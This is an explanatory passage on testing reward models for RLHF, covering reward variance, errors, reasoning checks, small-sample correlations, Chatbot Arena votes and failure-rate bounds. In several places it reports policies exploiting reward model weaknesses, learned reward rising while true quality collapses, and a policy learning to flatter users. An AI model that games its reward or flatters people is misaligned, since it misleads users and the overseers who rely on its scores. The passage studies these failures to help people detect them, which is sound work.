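Multiplying the second reward model's scores by 50 would fix the toy example, so they put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a reward model can spread its scores widely over the responses in a benchmark and still give nearly the same score to everything one particular policy writes. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, as they found in experiments with several language models. Low variance might also explain the trouble Malik and colleagues found with mismatched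 families, but neither group tested that.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a policy on each of six reward models and used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy's low correlation is partly due to one artificial reward model, which ranked every response perfectly but whose scores the researchers had deliberately squeezed together.

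High variance is not evidence that a reward model is accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate. Policies trained on it gained the most learned reward, but that gain didn't carry over to the true reward. Variance also doesn't matter for best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Measuring variance is easy because it requires no labels. A tester can draw 16 responses to each of a few hundred training prompts and compare the spread of scores within each prompt with the spread on a fixed reference set. A very small spread is a sign that training may be slow, which an accuracy test would miss.

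### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) argues that some wrong scores can even improve training. For example, a policy might give a half-right answer to a maths problem 50% of the time, a right answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If these earn 0.5, 1 and 0, the average score is 0.26. The push on each kind of answer is its probability times the gap between its score and the average, which is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for half-right answers and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for right ones. The policy therefore first learns to give mostly half-right answers, and may keep doing so for a long time. If half-right answers wrongly earn 0, the average is 0.01 and only right answers get a positive push.

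Shang and colleagues also identify errors that make little difference. A wrong score below the policy's starting average usually does no harm, unless it belongs to one of the best responses. Wrong scores for very rare responses are also harmless, but only for a while. Their proof requires these responses to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the guarantee is of little use for long runs.

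Accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues tried versions that weight each error by how much it is expected to harm a given policy, and these usually predicted the trained policy's performance better. They add that the correlation "can still be weak". Their proofs cover only a simplified policy with a single prompt, but their experiments used real language models.

### Checking the reason as well as the verdict

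Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses, so a tester can check the reasons as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation has gone terribly. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply over the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A test that scores only the choice counts this as a success.

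Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that agreed with human labels on 74.7% and 74.1% of the pairs in one benchmark. The first gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, and the second for 40%. When they trained a policy on each model, the learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained on the second model improved, but the quality of the policy trained on the first collapsed.

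Across seven reward models and three benchmarks, the share of correct verdicts correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of correct verdicts with matching reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of that gap comes from one run that collapsed. If we leave that run out and recalculate from the printed scores, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.81 to 0.92 with reasons. Checking reasons still does better on all three benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin. Two of the remaining six reward models were trained specifically to give matching reasons, so they are weak evidence about reward models trained in the usual way.

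Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and checked for matches. A pair may have several good reasons, so a strict check could reject a valid one.

Most reward models output only a number, with no explanation for a tester to read. A tester can check for the same weakness by writing pairs in which the better response lacks the likely shortcut. Here, the pair could be a sympathetic reply in plain prose and a clinical one with bullet points.

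### Counting reward models instead of prompts

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the response that suits a particular user, using 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets that user's criteria. Scores on the benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, as judged by a language model. For two older personalised test sets, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy.

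These figures come from only six reward models. Two unrelated rankings of six things reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs per topic. Using that many pairs makes each accuracy estimate precise, but each reward model still supplies only one data point for testing whether accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance.

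*PRMB* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, reports that scores on a specialised benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results (p = 0.036), compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2 (p = 0.067). These p-values suggest a sample of about nine reward models, which is far too few to show that the specialised benchmark is the better predictor. The best-of-N results also measured only how closely the chosen response resembled a counsellor's reference reply.

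The problem also appears outside language models. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they fit test preferences led to policies of similar quality on 12 simulated control tasks.

### What users preferred

So far, every outcome in these comparisons has been a benchmark, a language model's judgement or another reward model's score. These are also tests, and they can miss the same problems that the unit tests miss. For example, a policy that learned to flatter its users could still do well on maths and coding benchmarks.

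Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, went further and tested trained models with real users. They had nine popular reward models, chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores, each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one for each reward model, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the policy favour the chosen response in a pair without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

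The best predictor of these votes was how accurately a reward model had predicted older votes, with a correlation of about 0.77 across nine reward models (95% interval 0.22 to 0.95). Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine models, so chance probably inflated the highest correlation somewhat. Both sets of votes also came from the same website, which gave this measure an advantage. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome.

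A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average score did, at up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area. This is a reason for test writers to set a pass mark for each category instead of one for the average.

The votes also give a rough failure rate. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a rating of 1178 before the extra training. The best of the nine policies reached 1216, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of its comparisons with the original. Four of the nine ended up between 1172 and 1176, so their reward models, which had looked strong on a benchmark, gave users no visible benefit. With so few policies, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

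This is the best evidence from live use, but it is limited. DPO trained the policies only on responses the original model had already written, so they had less chance to exploit the reward model's errors than they would under PPO. Voting after a brief comparison also favours answers that please immediately, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well with trial users. No published study appears to have tracked reward models with known test scores in a real product and counted the failures.

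### What no failures can rule out

Suppose 17 reward models pass a set of tests, a team trains a policy on each, and none of the policies fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁷. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the one-sided 95% level, makes that chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

So up to about one passing reward model in six could still lead to failure.

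| Passing reward models, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation treats the reward models as independent. Seventeen variants of one recipe share most of their faults, and are worth fewer than 17.

The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, 14 reward models scored above 49, and none of them produced a policy that ended up worse than it started. But the same Tulu model reached 60.3 after training with DPO, and four of the 14 reward models produced less than half that gain. All four were mismatched with the policy or its prompts. Someone who chooses the definition of failure after seeing these results can report a failure rate of either 0% or 29%.

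### Validating your own tests

A team can run the same kind of study on its own tests, with a small policy to keep the cost down.

1. Write down the pass mark, the definition of failure and the number of reward models before training anything.

2. Make reward models of varying quality. Some should come from the ordinary procedure with different seeds and samples of data. Others should have planted faults, from mild to severe. If they are all either excellent or terrible, the correlation will look impressive and say nothing about borderline cases.

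3. Use the same starting policy, optimiser, settings and length of training for all of them, as close as possible to the real run. Train a few policies again with new seeds to see how much results vary by luck.

4. Train on every reward model, including those that fail the tests, and judge the final policy. If the real process picks the best checkpoint, pick it the same way here, with the same judge.

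5. Measure the outcome with something that had no part in the reward. If human approval is both the training signal and the evaluation, failures in the two will go together, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns. Rule-based checks are better where they exist, and otherwise different people with different instructions can judge the responses without knowing which policy wrote them.

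6. Report the failure rate among passing reward models that came from the ordinary procedure. The ones with planted faults show whether the tests can detect trouble, but their number is the team's choice, so including them would distort the rate.

7. If the team changes the tests after seeing the results, check the new version on reward models it hasn't used yet.

*SeekJudge* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, has a useful measure for the fifth step. The researchers recorded how much the pass rate rose during training according to the reward model, and how much it rose according to a rule-based check of the same attempts. If the pass rate rises from 30% to 50% according to the reward model but from 28% to 40% according to the rules, then 8 of the 20 points gained are unconfirmed, and the team should read some of the attempts on which the two disagree.

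In an invented example of the whole study, a team makes 24 reward models, 12 in the ordinary way and 12 with planted faults. The tests pass all the ordinary ones and reject all the faulty ones. The team then trains a policy on each reward model. One of the 12 policies trained on passing models fails, compared with eight of the 12 trained on rejected models. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), so the tests clearly predict failure. But the failure rate among passing reward models could still be as high as 34%. To get that limit below 10%, the team would need at least 46 passing reward models with no more than one failure.
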